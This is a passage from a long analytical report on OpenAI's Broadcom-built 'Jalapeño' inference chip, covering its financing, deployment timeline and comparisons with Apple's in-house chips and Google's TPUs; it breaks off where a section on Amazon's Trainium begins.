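On Broadcom's September call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked how far AI companies could choose their own chips, since they often rely on cloud providers or Nvidia-related companies for land, power and buildings. Tan agreed that they use outside cloud services in the short term, but expected OpenAI and Anthropic to become hyperscalers (companies that run data centres on a vast scale) and operate their own sites as soon as they can. Until then, OpenAI needs hosts willing to give space to Jalapeño instead of hardware they could rent to anyone.

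### Who pays for the hardware

OpenAI does not necessarily own the chips it designs. In June 2026, Broadcom set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Thuener said the platform would bridge the gap between the AI companies' current cash flow and the large sums they need upfront. Broadcom does not lend the money directly; outside investors assess the risk and provide the capital for the equipment.

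The first $35 billion went to a one-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic. Broadcom had no new guarantees to announce in September, and Thuener said the terms of later deals would depend on the AI company and the investors. If OpenAI's hardware cost the same per gigawatt, the 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 would need about $46 billion, and all 10 gigawatts would need $350 billion. These figures are only a guide to the scale, because Anthropic is using Google's TPUs.

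Broadcom's share of the bill is smaller. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, divided Broadcom's forecast AI revenue by the gigawatts it had described and got $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. The true figure is probably higher, because Tan expected customers to deploy somewhat less than the total in that period. If they deployed 25 gigawatts instead of 30, the same revenue would be nearly $14 billion per gigawatt.

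Tan told Rasgon that Broadcom's accelerators cost less than half as much as GPUs. The saving on a whole deployment is proportionally smaller, because chips are only part of the cost. If the $35 billion includes $11.5 billion for Broadcom's chips and $23.5 billion for everything else, chips at twice the price would have raised the total to $46.5 billion, so the cheaper chips save about a quarter. Broadcom still makes a healthy profit on them. Its semiconductor business as a whole had a gross margin of about 67% in the quarter.

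Some of the risk may return to Broadcom through residual value guarantees, in which a company promises investors that used equipment will be worth at least a certain amount. For example, investors might buy $10 billion of racks, expecting to recover most of the money from the user's payments and $2 billion from the equipment at the end. If newer chips had reduced the equipment's value to $500 million by then, the guarantor would pay the $1.5 billion difference.

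This risk is larger for Jalapeño than for GPUs, which are easier to resell. The racks would be worth least when OpenAI no longer wanted them or could no longer pay, which is also when investors would be most likely to call on the guarantee.

Thuener described any guarantees as modest and low-risk. But on the same call, an analyst from the research firm Melius put Broadcom's maximum exposure on the first tranche at about $29 billion, more than 80% of the $35 billion, and Thuener said the figures still held. This suggests that investors wanted substantial protection before putting up the money, though a maximum exposure is not a forecast of losses. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) quoted Tan as saying Broadcom took part because it "makes economic sense for Broadcom to invest in and enable these guys".

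Tan estimated that an AI company could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. If so, a $35 billion deployment would bring in revenue equal to its purchase price in about 14 months, before the cost of electricity, staff and research. But at that rate, the 6.3 gigawatts that Broadcom expects OpenAI to deploy in 2027 and 2028 would have to generate almost $190 billion a year, so the investors are betting on demand for OpenAI's products as much as on the chip.

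### The deployment timetable

| Date | Step | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| May to early August 2026 | Broadcom ships Jalapeño | Done |
| End of 2026 | First deployment | OpenAI's target |
| Until January 2027 | OpenAI and data-centre partners gather reliability data | Under way in August |
| 2027 | 1.3 GW of Jalapeño | Contract, according to VectorShift |
| 2028 | More than 5 GW of Jalapeño and its successor | Broadcom has "line of sight" |
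| End of 2029 | 10 GW in total | Term sheet of October 2025 |

At the end of August, OpenAI still planned to put the first chips into service by the end of the year, Free Press Journal reported. Initial volumes will be small. Shan and colleagues say the next goal is 100 megawatts, or about 80,000 chips. They expect production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year.

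A chip that leaves the factory in December cannot do much work that year, because it still has to go into a rack, travel to a data centre and pass its tests. Even if Broadcom ships all 1.3 gigawatts on time, much of this capacity may not start serving users until 2028. When Tan discussed how much of the planned capacity would be ready in 2027 and 2028, he noted that he meant Broadcom's financial years, which end around the beginning of November.

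The 2028 target of five gigawatts would require about four million chips of Jalapeño's size, compared with one million in 2027. Jalapeño's successor was approaching tape-out in September 2026. If OpenAI meets its target, Jalapeño will have taken about 13 months from tape-out to first deployment, and about two years to reach high volume. At the same pace, the successor would first be deployed around the end of 2027 and reach high volume only in late 2028. Jalapeño would therefore have to supply most of the growth in the first half of 2028.

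If both forecasts come true, OpenAI will have 6.3 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and will need another 3.7 in 2029 to reach 10. Broadcom expects to deliver more than 3.7 gigawatts in 2028, so the original target remains achievable in theory. The third generation, already in development, could supply some of the last 3.7 gigawatts.

Tan's main doubt in September was whether customers could use the chips promptly. He said Broadcom could ship "significantly more" but had to consider whether the data centres would be ready. Millward reports that memory shortages and unfinished buildings can both delay deployment. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027, throughout the period when OpenAI plans to increase production of Jalapeño.

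In early December, OpenAI was still negotiating for some of the space. It was discussing roughly 300 megawatts with SB Energy, according to The Information, enough for up to 240,000 chips. That equals 23% of the capacity planned for 2027.

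## Apple's move to its own chips

In October 2025, in an analysis republished by Newsio, CNBC compared OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom to Apple's M-series, the chips Apple designs for its Macs, and summed up the idea as "control the semiconductors, control the experience". A few days earlier, Garfinkle (2025), in *OpenAI dreams of Apple*, had called OpenAI's developer conference "exceptionally Apple-coded". The Huxiu essay repeated the comparison with Apple in June 2026.

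Apple's record varies widely by type of chip. It replaced Intel's processors across the Mac range in three years. Replacing Qualcomm's modems, which connect a phone to the mobile network, has taken eight years so far and isn't finished.

### From P.A. Semi to the iPhone 4

Apple announced on 23 April 2008 that it was buying P.A. Semi, a Californian chip designer with 150 employees. *Apple purchases alum's microchip company* (Maiellaro, 2008) put the price at $278 million, or nearly $1.9 million per employee. *Apple Buys Semiconductor Maker* (2008) called the strategy "baffling". P.A. Semi's processors belonged to IBM's PowerPC line, which Apple had already decided to drop from the Mac, and many hardware companies were then leaving the chip business. Apple probably wanted the engineers, who specialized in low-power designs, more than the products.

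The first result, the A4, came two years later. It was a system on a chip, which puts the processor, graphics and other circuits on one piece of silicon. According to AppleInsider, Apple used it in the first iPad, the iPhone 4, an iPod Touch and an Apple TV, which spread the cost of one design across four products.

Freedman's *Apple Will Move Macs to Custom Silicon, Details Transition From Intel* reports that Apple had shipped more than 2 billion of its own chips by June 2020. The price of P.A. Semi comes to 14 cents for each of those chips, though twelve years of engineering salaries cost far more. Apple had a decade of practice, on products it updated every year, before it began replacing Intel's chips in Macs.

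### Replacing Intel in the Mac

On 22 June 2020 Apple announced that it would move the Mac to its own chips over about two years (Apple, 2020). The new chips would replace AMD's graphics processors as well as Intel's main processors, according to TechCentral.ie's *Apple details an impressive, aggressive transition to Macs with its own processors* (2020).

The hard part was getting other companies' software to run on the new chips. Programs for Intel Macs used Intel's instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can carry out, but the new chips used a different one, from the British company Arm. Apple gave developers tools that could build a single app for both kinds of Mac, and said most developers would need only a few days to get their apps running. For $500, a developer could join a programme that included the loan of a test Mac built around an iPad chip. A translator called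 Rosetta 2 let the new Macs run apps that hadn't been updated. Apple could do this because it already controlled the operating system, the programming tools and the computer.

In its announcement, Apple promised "industry-leading performance per watt" but gave no figures. It published some in November 2020 with the first Mac chip, the M1. Apple said that at 10 watts the M1 was up to twice as fast as the latest PC laptop chip, and that it could match that chip's peak speed on a quarter of the power. By those figures, the M1's advantage in performance per watt was up to twofold at 10 watts and fourfold at the PC chip's peak speed, so the result depends on the speed at which the chips are compared, as it does in Jalapeño's tests.

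Some of the gain came from better manufacturing. Intel made its own processors and had fallen behind TSMC, which made the M1 on a 5-nanometre process. Leaving Intel therefore gave Apple a more advanced manufacturing process as well as a better chip design.

Apple also gained control over its schedule because, as Freedman noted, it no longer had to tie new Macs to Intel's release dates. The first M1 Macs arrived by the end of 2020 as planned, but even with this control, Apple kept selling the last Intel model, the Mac Pro, until June 2023, a year later than it had intended.

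The iPhone 18 Pro is a more recent example of a company designing the chip and the device together. Apple moved the memory from on top of the processor to beside it, so the processor could sit directly against a larger cooling chamber (Apple, 2026). Apple credits the redesigned cooling with up to 40% more sustained performance than in the previous model. A supplier selling one chip to many phone makers would find it harder to shape the package around one phone's cooling system.

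### Eight years of trying to replace Qualcomm

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, ordered the development of a modem in 2018, according to *Inside Apple's Spectacular Failure to Build a Key Part* (Tilley and Yang, 2023). Apple hired thousands of engineers for the project. At the time, it was fighting Qualcomm in court over royalties and buying modems from Intel.

That arrangement ended in April 2019. Apple settled with Qualcomm and signed a multiyear supply agreement, and within hours Intel gave up on 5G modems for smartphones. The Information reported that Qualcomm's shares rose 23% on the news. Apple then took over the work Intel had abandoned, buying its modem business for $1 billion. Intel had entered the market in 2010 by paying $1.4 billion for Infineon's modem operation, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's iPhone modem design is three years behind Qualcomm*.

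Apple planned to have its modem ready for the 2023 iPhones. In tests in late 2022, the chip was too slow and overheated easily, and its circuit board would have filled half the phone. In September 2023, Apple extended its supply deal with Qualcomm by three years. It had little choice, because Intel had left the market and Apple's own modem did not work.

iMore's *Apple's iPhone 15 is missing a key component* says that Apple had not expected a modem to be so complex, and that hiring thousands of engineers, which had worked for processors, did not work this time. One likely reason is that a processor mostly has to run software that Apple writes or can influence. A modem has to work with the equipment of hundreds of mobile operators, across many frequency bands and several generations of network standards. When a call drops in a distant country, Apple can't fix the problem by changing the network.

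Apple released its first modem, the C1, in early 2025, about seven years after Cook's order, whereas P.A. Semi's engineers had delivered the A4 in two years. The C1X followed only six months later in the iPhone Air, with 30% better power efficiency than the modem in the iPhone 16 Pro, according to TechInsights' *iPhone Air*. The C2 of September 2026 uses 15% less energy than the C1X and adds millimetre-wave 5G in the United States, a very fast, short-range signal that the C1X could not receive.

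Together, the two efficiency figures imply that the C2 uses at least a third less energy than the modem in the iPhone 16 Pro, a Qualcomm part from 2024. They don't cover Qualcomm's newer modems.

Apple still uses Qualcomm modems in some iPhones. A teardown found Qualcomm's X80 in the US version of the iPhone 18 Pro Max, while the smaller iPhone 18 Pro uses Apple's own C2 everywhere, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Max in U.S. Equipped With Qualcomm's Snapdragon X80 Modem* (2026). BGR's *Apple's C2 5G Modem Will Reportedly Feature On All iPhone 18 Models* was therefore wrong. The previous year's Pro Max also had the X80. Apple has not explained the split. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max Have Different Modems* (2026) suggested that Apple may not have had enough C2 chips, since the new iPhone Duo also needs them.

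Qualcomm is now losing Apple's business quickly. In July 2026 its chief executive said supply constraints would make revenue from Apple fall faster than expected (Mendes, 2026, *Qualcomm says supply constraints are shrinking its Apple business*). Dong's *高通电话会* (2026), an account of Qualcomm's earnings call, reports that the company expected Apple's orders to halve in the December quarter from the previous quarter. Qualcomm also planned to raise its chip prices by a double-digit percentage, which shows why a large customer might tolerate years of failure to develop its own modem.

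Apple still depended on Qualcomm for most of the eight years, though. It had to sign agreements with Qualcomm in 2019 and again in 2023, while paying thousands of engineers to develop a replacement for Qualcomm's modems. Using its own modem saves Apple the price of Qualcomm's chip, but Apple may still owe royalties because Qualcomm's patents also cover cellular technology in other companies' chips.

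### What Apple still buys

Apple designs its own processor cores but licenses the instruction set from Arm, which it founded as a joint venture with the computer maker Acorn and the chip company VLSI Technology. In 2023 Apple signed a new agreement with Arm that "extends beyond 2040", according to AppleInsider. Apple evidently sees little to gain from inventing an instruction set and asking every developer to move their software again.

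Apple has never owned a factory for its processors. Samsung made the A4, and Apple later moved to TSMC, so a chip designer can change manufacturers between generations if it has the time and money. TSMC made the A18 Pro of 2024 on its N3E process, according to TechInsights' *Apple iPhone News*. It uses the same process for the small connection chiplet in Jalapeño. The A20 Pro in the iPhone 18 Pro already uses a 2-nanometre process, which reports in TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 18 Preview* also attribute to TSMC.

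Apple also buys its memory from other companies. Samsung is the main supplier for the iPhone 18 Pro Max, and SK Hynix and Micron also supply memory, according to *iPhone 18 Pro models use different 5G modems in first for Apple* (2026). Eighteen years after buying P.A. Semi, Apple depends on other companies for advanced manufacturing and memory, as OpenAI does. Apple has the advantage of three memory suppliers and a much longer history as a TSMC customer.

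### How far the comparison with OpenAI holds

The M-series comparison works best for chip design. Apple designed its chips around macOS and its apps, and OpenAI designed Jalapeño around its models and the traffic they receive. OpenAI has an easier job in one respect. Apple had to persuade thousands of developers to update their programs. OpenAI has to rewrite its own kernels, but nobody else has to change anything, because people use ChatGPT the same way whichever chip produces the answer.

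Apple and OpenAI both rely on TSMC to make their chips. Intel, Apple's previous supplier, had weaker factories than TSMC. But Nvidia also uses TSMC, so OpenAI's advantage has to come from design alone, which makes a lasting lead like Apple's over Intel less likely.

Apple can spread the cost of designing a chip over far more units than OpenAI can, but even for OpenAI that cost is small relative to the price of each chip. Suppose a chip costs $500 million to design. Spread over 100 million phones, that is $5 each, or 0.4% of the iPhone 18 Pro's starting price of $1,199. Spread over the roughly one million Jalapeño chips planned for 2027, it is $500 each. Rasgon's estimate of Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt implies that customers pay about $14,000 for each chip of Jalapeño's size and its share of the network, so the design would add only about 3.5%.

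The larger difference is in how each company recovers the cost of its chips. Apple recovers the cost of a chip, with a profit, when it sells the phone. The customer then pays for the electricity and notices better efficiency as longer battery life. OpenAI or its investors must pay for the chip upfront and earn the money back over several years of service, some of it to free users. OpenAI also pays for the power, directly or through its hosts, so a more efficient chip lowers its own bills. It bears the loss if demand falls short.

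The comparison is weakest on replacing a supplier. A Mac has one main processor, so each M1 Mac used Apple's chip instead of Intel's. Jalapeño joins a growing fleet of chips from several suppliers. CNBC's analysis listed plans for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 of AMD's and 10 of OpenAI's own design through Broadcom. If all three went ahead in full, OpenAI's design would make up 38% of the total. Three weeks after the Broadcom announcement, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon for access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia processors, RTÉ reported.

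OpenAI also still trains its models on Nvidia hardware, which is like Apple selling Macs with its own chips but having to write macOS on Intel machines.

OpenAI's position with its suppliers is closer to Apple's with the modem, where Apple has used the old and new parts side by side for almost two years. Using both is easier for OpenAI than it was for Apple. Apple may have to replace a customer's phone if the modem is bad, but if a Jalapeño rack fails, OpenAI can send the requests to Nvidia's chips. OpenAI can therefore start using an imperfect first generation sooner. Jalapeño also runs in buildings whose networks OpenAI helps to design, while a phone modem has to work with the networks of hundreds of outside operators.

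OpenAI may yet sell its own devices. It bought io, a start-up founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for $6.4 billion in shares. A device would bring in money when sold, as an iPhone does. But it would need a different chip, since Jalapeño's 700 watts would drain a phone battery in a minute or two.

Broadcom supplied a wireless networking component for the iPhone until Apple replaced it with the N1, its own Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip, in the iPhone 17 series. Apple had bought P.A. Semi 17 years earlier. OpenAI could likewise take over some of Broadcom's work in later generations, starting with the physical layout, but it would first have to build a team that can do it.

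## Google's TPUs

Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a closer precedent for Jalapeño than any Apple chip. It started as an inference chip for data centres, while Google kept buying GPUs for training. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) described the first version. Its co-authors included Richard Ho and Thomas Norrie, who later led OpenAI's chip team.

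### A chip for voice search

Google began discussing special hardware for its data centres in 2006. At first it saw no need, because the few programs that could use such hardware ran practically for free on spare capacity. That changed in 2013, when Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech-recognition neural networks would require its data centres to double their computing capacity. Google wanted an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and had one in service 15 months after starting the project.

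The engineers saved time by keeping the chip simple. It sat on a card that fitted into a disk slot in an existing server, and the server sent it each instruction. It multiplied 8-bit integers in a grid of 256 × 256 cells, which worked on the same principle as Jalapeño's matrix engine. Each cell did one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, at 700 million cycles a second, for a peak speed of

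256 × 256 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel processor and Nvidia's K80, a GPU card with two dies. They used six applications that represented 95% of the demand for neural-network inference in Google's data centres. On average, weighted by actual use, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the Intel processor and 15 times as fast as one K80 die. Results varied widely by application, from no faster than the GPU to 60 times as fast.

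Much of the TPU's advantage came from limits on response time. For the application below, the developer wanted 99% of requests to finish within 7 milliseconds. The GPU could meet this limit only with small batches, which left most of its capacity unused.

| Chip | Batch size | Time within which 99% of requests finish | Requests per second | Share of the chip's own maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processor | 16 | 7.2 ms | 5,482 | 42% |
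| K80 die | 16 | 6.7 ms | 13,461 | 37% |
| TPU | 200 | 7.0 ms | 225,000 | 80% |

"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" attributes the TPU's steady timing partly to its lack of caches, prefetching and out-of-order execution. A decade later, OpenAI's team included all three in Jalapeño.

A server with TPUs did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a server with K80s. Excluding the power used by the host processors, the advantage was 25 to 29 times, the measure Google had used to justify the project. The paper gives no prices, which Google treats as confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the chip met its target of ten times the cost-performance. The K80 was also a fairly weak comparison because it was not designed mainly for inference, and the paper predicted that its successors would do better.

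The TPU's weak point was its slow memory. To reach full speed, it had to do about 1,350 multiply-and-add operations with each byte of weights, and four of the six applications did 200 or fewer. Google calculated that the K80's faster type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed. A larger grid would have made it slightly slower, because more of the cells would have been empty.

### What training required

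The first TPU was badly suited to training. Training changes each weight by tiny amounts, many thousands of times, and the chip's 8-bit integers have only 256 possible values. If neighbouring values are 0.01 apart and an update changes a weight by 0.0001, rounding erases the change. Training chips therefore use floating-point numbers, which are much closer together near zero.

They also need more memory, because the system has to keep intermediate results from each layer until it has calculated how to correct the weights. The first TPU treated weights as read-only and fetched them at just 34 GB/s.

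Training a large model also takes many chips, which have to combine their corrections to the model's weights after every step. If a model has 100 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes, a full set of corrections is 200 GB. Sending it takes 20 seconds over a 10 GB/s link and 0.2 seconds over a 1 TB/s link. Without fast links, most of the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

The second-generation TPU, in 2017, was the first that could train models, according to a Google history of the chip. Google connected the chips into pods, large groups with their own high-speed network. A pod had up to 1,024 chips in the third generation and 4,096 in the fourth. Ironwood, the seventh generation, has 9,216 chips per pod, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*.

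Google also had to make thousands of chips usable by people who do not write kernels, so it built a compiler, XLA, that turns code from general AI frameworks into instructions for TPUs. One of XLA's techniques is to merge operations. If a program multiplies two matrices, adds a number to each result and sets any negative results to zero, a simple system would write the results to memory after each operation and read them back for the next. With 1 GB of results, merging the three operations avoids 4 GB of memory traffic.

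Programmers outside Google still have to do some work to use TPUs. Lightricks, a company that makes video-generation models, moved its code to JAX, Google's framework, and then completed 40% more training steps a day, according to Google Cloud. Google now also offers TorchTPU, which lets programmers run code written in PyTorch, a widely used framework, on TPUs without learning a special interface.

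OpenAI has less need for a general compiler because it serves a small number of model families on Jalapeño, and Codex can write kernels for each one. Writing kernels this way would not be enough if OpenAI wanted to sell the chip to customers with thousands of different programs.

### Separate chips for training and inference

In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google had predicted several years earlier that demand for inference would grow, and that agents made it worthwhile to have a separate chip for each job. Each chip can still do the other's job, but less efficiently. Google also used different chips for training and inference in 2015, but it now designs both.

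| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training | Inference and reinforcement learning | Inference |
| High-bandwidth memory per chip | About 210 GB | 288 GB | 216 GB |
| Chips in one connected system | 9,600 | 1,152 | 2,048 across 16 racks |
| Host processor | Google's Axion | Google's Axion | AMD or Nvidia |

A full pod of TPU 8t reaches 121 exaflops (121 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second), or 12.6 petaflops per chip, close to the 13.4 petaflops of Jalapeño's B0 version at 4-bit precision. Google says the pod has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood pod. Some of the gain probably comes from support for 4-bit arithmetic, which heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* lists among the changes. A training run that needs higher precision would gain less.

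Google says its network can connect up to a million chips into one cluster. At that size, some part is always failing, and one failure can interrupt the work of thousands of chips. Google aims for 97% "goodput", the share of time the system spends making useful progress. At that rate, a 60-day run would lose about two days, compared with six days at 90%. To reach the target, the system detects faulty links automatically, and optical switches reroute connections around broken hardware.

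TPU 8i depends less on enormous pods and more on quick access to data. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) connect the new designs to the spread of mixture-of-experts and reasoning models. Google doubled the bandwidth between chips and shortened the longest route across the network by more than half. It also added a circuit for combining partial results, which Jalapeño does with a separate on-chip network.

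Each TPU 8i has 384 MB of fast on-chip memory, three times as much as before. Vahdat writes that this keeps a model's active working set entirely on the chip, and that Google chose the size with KV caches in mind. But whether the cache fits depends heavily on the model. For Llama 3 70B, 384 MB holds the cache for fewer than 1,200 tokens, and the 442 GB across all 1,152 chips in a pod holds the caches for about ten conversations of 128,000 tokens. A pod could hold many more conversations for models with compressed caches, but long agent sessions will probably still need the slower memory beside the chip.

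Google says TPU 8i does 80% more work per dollar than the previous generation, which would cut the cost of each answer by about 44%. It also says both chips do up to twice as much work per watt as Ironwood. OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell instead, so the two companies' figures cannot show which chip is more efficient.

In November 2026, Google added two more versions of its eighth-generation TPU (Dotson, 2026, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*). TPU 8i Max has twice the arithmetic speed, on-chip memory and memory bandwidth of TPU 8i. TPU 8tx is for companies and governments that want to run models alongside confidential data. In mid-November, Google Cloud still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", and Ironwood was the newest TPU generally available to customers.

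Google trains and serves Gemini, its main family of models, on TPUs. In December 2024 it said it had used TPUs for all of Gemini 2.0's training and inference. Vahdat writes that TPUs have powered Gemini for years and that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, helped design the eighth generation. He does not name a Gemini version trained or served on that generation.

### Broadcom's contract

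Google still relies on Broadcom. In April 2026, Broadcom disclosed two long-term agreements with Google, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* (2026). Broadcom agreed to develop and supply future generations of TPUs in one, and to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031 in the other.

Google chose to extend its relationship with Broadcom even though it has more than a decade of experience with TPUs and a second design partner in MediaTek. This makes it less likely that OpenAI will want to do all of Broadcom's work itself after two or three generations.

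### From in-house chip to product

Google first rented TPUs to outsiders through its own cloud service, while owning the chips and running the data centres itself. In 2026 it began placing them in other companies' buildings. The Tom's Hardware article *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* describes the first sales to external customers. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that Oracle, a rival cloud provider, is buying TPU 8t and 8i chips and will rent them out from 2027 to large customers it shares with Google.

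Alphabet, Google's parent company, said sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to its cloud growth in the third quarter of 2026. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion, but Alphabet did not report TPU sales separately.

Google also takes on financial risk to get TPUs into more buildings. By July 2026 it had guaranteed up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, up from $6.5 billion in September 2025, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026). A small cloud company may have trouble leasing a large site because the landlord worries that the company will fail. If Google guarantees the rent, the landlord can accept the tenant and Google gains a place for its chips, but Google could end up paying for buildings that nobody needs.

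Anthropic is the largest known outside customer for Google's TPUs. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of them, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026, according to Sina's *Anthropic 扩大谷歌云 TPU 使用 赋能下一代 Claude 模型* (2026). In April Anthropic (2026) announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom, which it called its "most significant compute commitment to date".

Parekh lists three sums from the filing for Anthropic's share sale and puts the total at roughly $400 billion. An amended filing in November raised the Google Cloud commitment from $114.5 billion to at least $121.3 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

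| Spending | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| TPU systems leased through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases |
| Computing from Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion | Anthropic owes the money even if it leaves the capacity unused, but pays only as Google delivers |
| More TPU computing, 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion | Anthropic's estimate of what it could spend |

The $400 billion total overstates what Anthropic has committed to spend on TPUs, because the last item is an estimate and the filing does not give the TPU share of the Google Cloud capacity. Only the $161.2 billion is clearly a commitment for TPUs. That amount alone is more than four times the $35 billion deployment that Broadcom's financing platform began with.

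Anthropic can defer part of its chip rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that $42 billion of notes cover the rent, with interest that compounds instead of being due in cash. At 9% a year, each dollar left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.54. Deferring payment helps while Anthropic is growing quickly, but makes the chips considerably more expensive if revenue arrives late.

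Google is also one of Anthropic's investors. It can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets, according to Rijo. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that the November filing also gave Google an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offer price, and that any purchase would reduce a separate Google financing facility by the same amount. Some of the money Google provides may return to it as payment for computing. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Google could lose both a customer and part of its investment.

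Anthropic has kept other suppliers, and its filing also lists Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The company also plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

**Meta**, which designs its own accelerators, was close to two more agreements in early December 2026. One was a five-year lease of about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI, a venture of Alphabet and Blackstone, according to *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026). The other was for computing from Google Cloud. Each could be worth tens of billions of dollars, but the companies were still negotiating.

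Crux has $5 billion in equity from Blackstone and plans to rent out 500 megawatts of TPUs in 2027. Meta's lease would take three-quarters of that capacity. A new company that relies so heavily on one customer has little protection if that customer leaves, which may explain the five-year lease.

### OpenAI and the TPU

OpenAI began renting TPUs through Google Cloud in 2025. Nvidia then made a new deal with OpenAI, and OpenAI said it had no current plans to use TPUs, according to Parekh. The rental appears to have been more of a trial than a change of supplier.

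In late October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs. Bloomberg confirmed the plan with a person familiar with it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026). Neither report gave a price or quantity, and OpenAI and Google declined to comment to Bloomberg. A few days later, LeMagIT's *L’idée discutable d’OpenAI d’acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026) described the plan as half-confirmed by OpenAI. Parekh treats the plan as one OpenAI announced, which the earlier reports do not support.

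Other evidence suggests that OpenAI is serious about using TPUs. It advertised for an engineer to lead the optimization of its frontier models on TPUs, for training as well as inference. A week before the reports, it said it would offer its models through Google Cloud, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips, The Information Reports* (2026). Oracle, which hosts some of OpenAI's computing, announced its TPU service the same day as The Information's report but has not named the customers.

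TPUs could help OpenAI most with training, where Jalapeño offers no alternative to Nvidia. But OpenAI would need to adapt its training software and test it on very long runs, where a small numerical error or an unreliable network can waste weeks.

TPUs would do less to diversify OpenAI's supply chain because, like Jalapeño, they depend on Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers. OpenAI would also be buying from a company whose Gemini models compete with ChatGPT, and Google would have to decide how many of its scarce chips to sell.

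### Why Google still uses Nvidia's chips

Google does not publish how much it spends on Nvidia's chips, but one large rental contract indicates the scale. From October 2026 to June 2029, Google will pay SpaceX about $920 million a month to use roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That comes to about $30 billion over 33 months, or about $8,400 per chip per month. The chips are in the data centres of xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

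Tech Times connects the deal to the shortage of computing power. The GPUs were already in data centres, whereas new TPUs would need factory capacity, a building and a power connection. Google was also supplying TPUs to Anthropic at the time, so it was still short of computing power despite designing its own chip.

Google Cloud's customers are another reason to keep Nvidia's chips. Many have written software for CUDA for years and would move to another cloud company if Google offered only TPUs. Google can choose which chips Gemini runs on, but it has much less influence over which chips its customers use.

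### OpenAI's position beside Google's

Google started work on its first TPU in 2013 and is now on its eighth generation. OpenAI has gained some of Google's experience by hiring Google engineers, but hiring can't replace a decade of running its own chips in service and dealing with the faults that appear only at scale. TPUs also handle work for Search, Photos and Maps as well as Gemini, so Google has more uses for an old chip than OpenAI has for a Jalapeño that is too slow for OpenAI's newest models.

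ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) calls Google unique among the largest cloud companies in making chips for training as well as inference. This overlooks Amazon's Trainium, but Google can develop, train and serve a model without Nvidia, which OpenAI cannot do with Jalapeño alone.

Google also designs many of its data centres around TPUs, including the cooling and power management. Vahdat writes that Google's data centres now deliver six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years ago, a figure that includes gains from better chips. OpenAI still rents most of its space, but the difference has narrowed because Google now rents from SpaceX and guarantees leases on other companies' buildings.

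The largest difference between Google and OpenAI is money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 and expected to spend $195 billion to $205 billion over the year. OpenAI's 10 gigawatts of custom chips might cost $350 billion, which Alphabet would spend in less than two years at its current rate. Alphabet can draw on large profits from advertising and cloud services, while OpenAI relies on outside investors.

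Even Alphabet had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning it spent more cash than it brought in. Its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading following the results. But Google can recover part of the cost of its TPUs from Anthropic and other customers, including its competitors. OpenAI cannot do this while it keeps Jalapeño for itself.

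## Amazon's Trainium chips

Amazon designs AI chips mainly to rent them out through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which had sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Outside customers for Amazon's Trainium accelerators include Anthropic and OpenAI, which is also building up its own custom chip programme.

### From Annapurna Labs to Trainium

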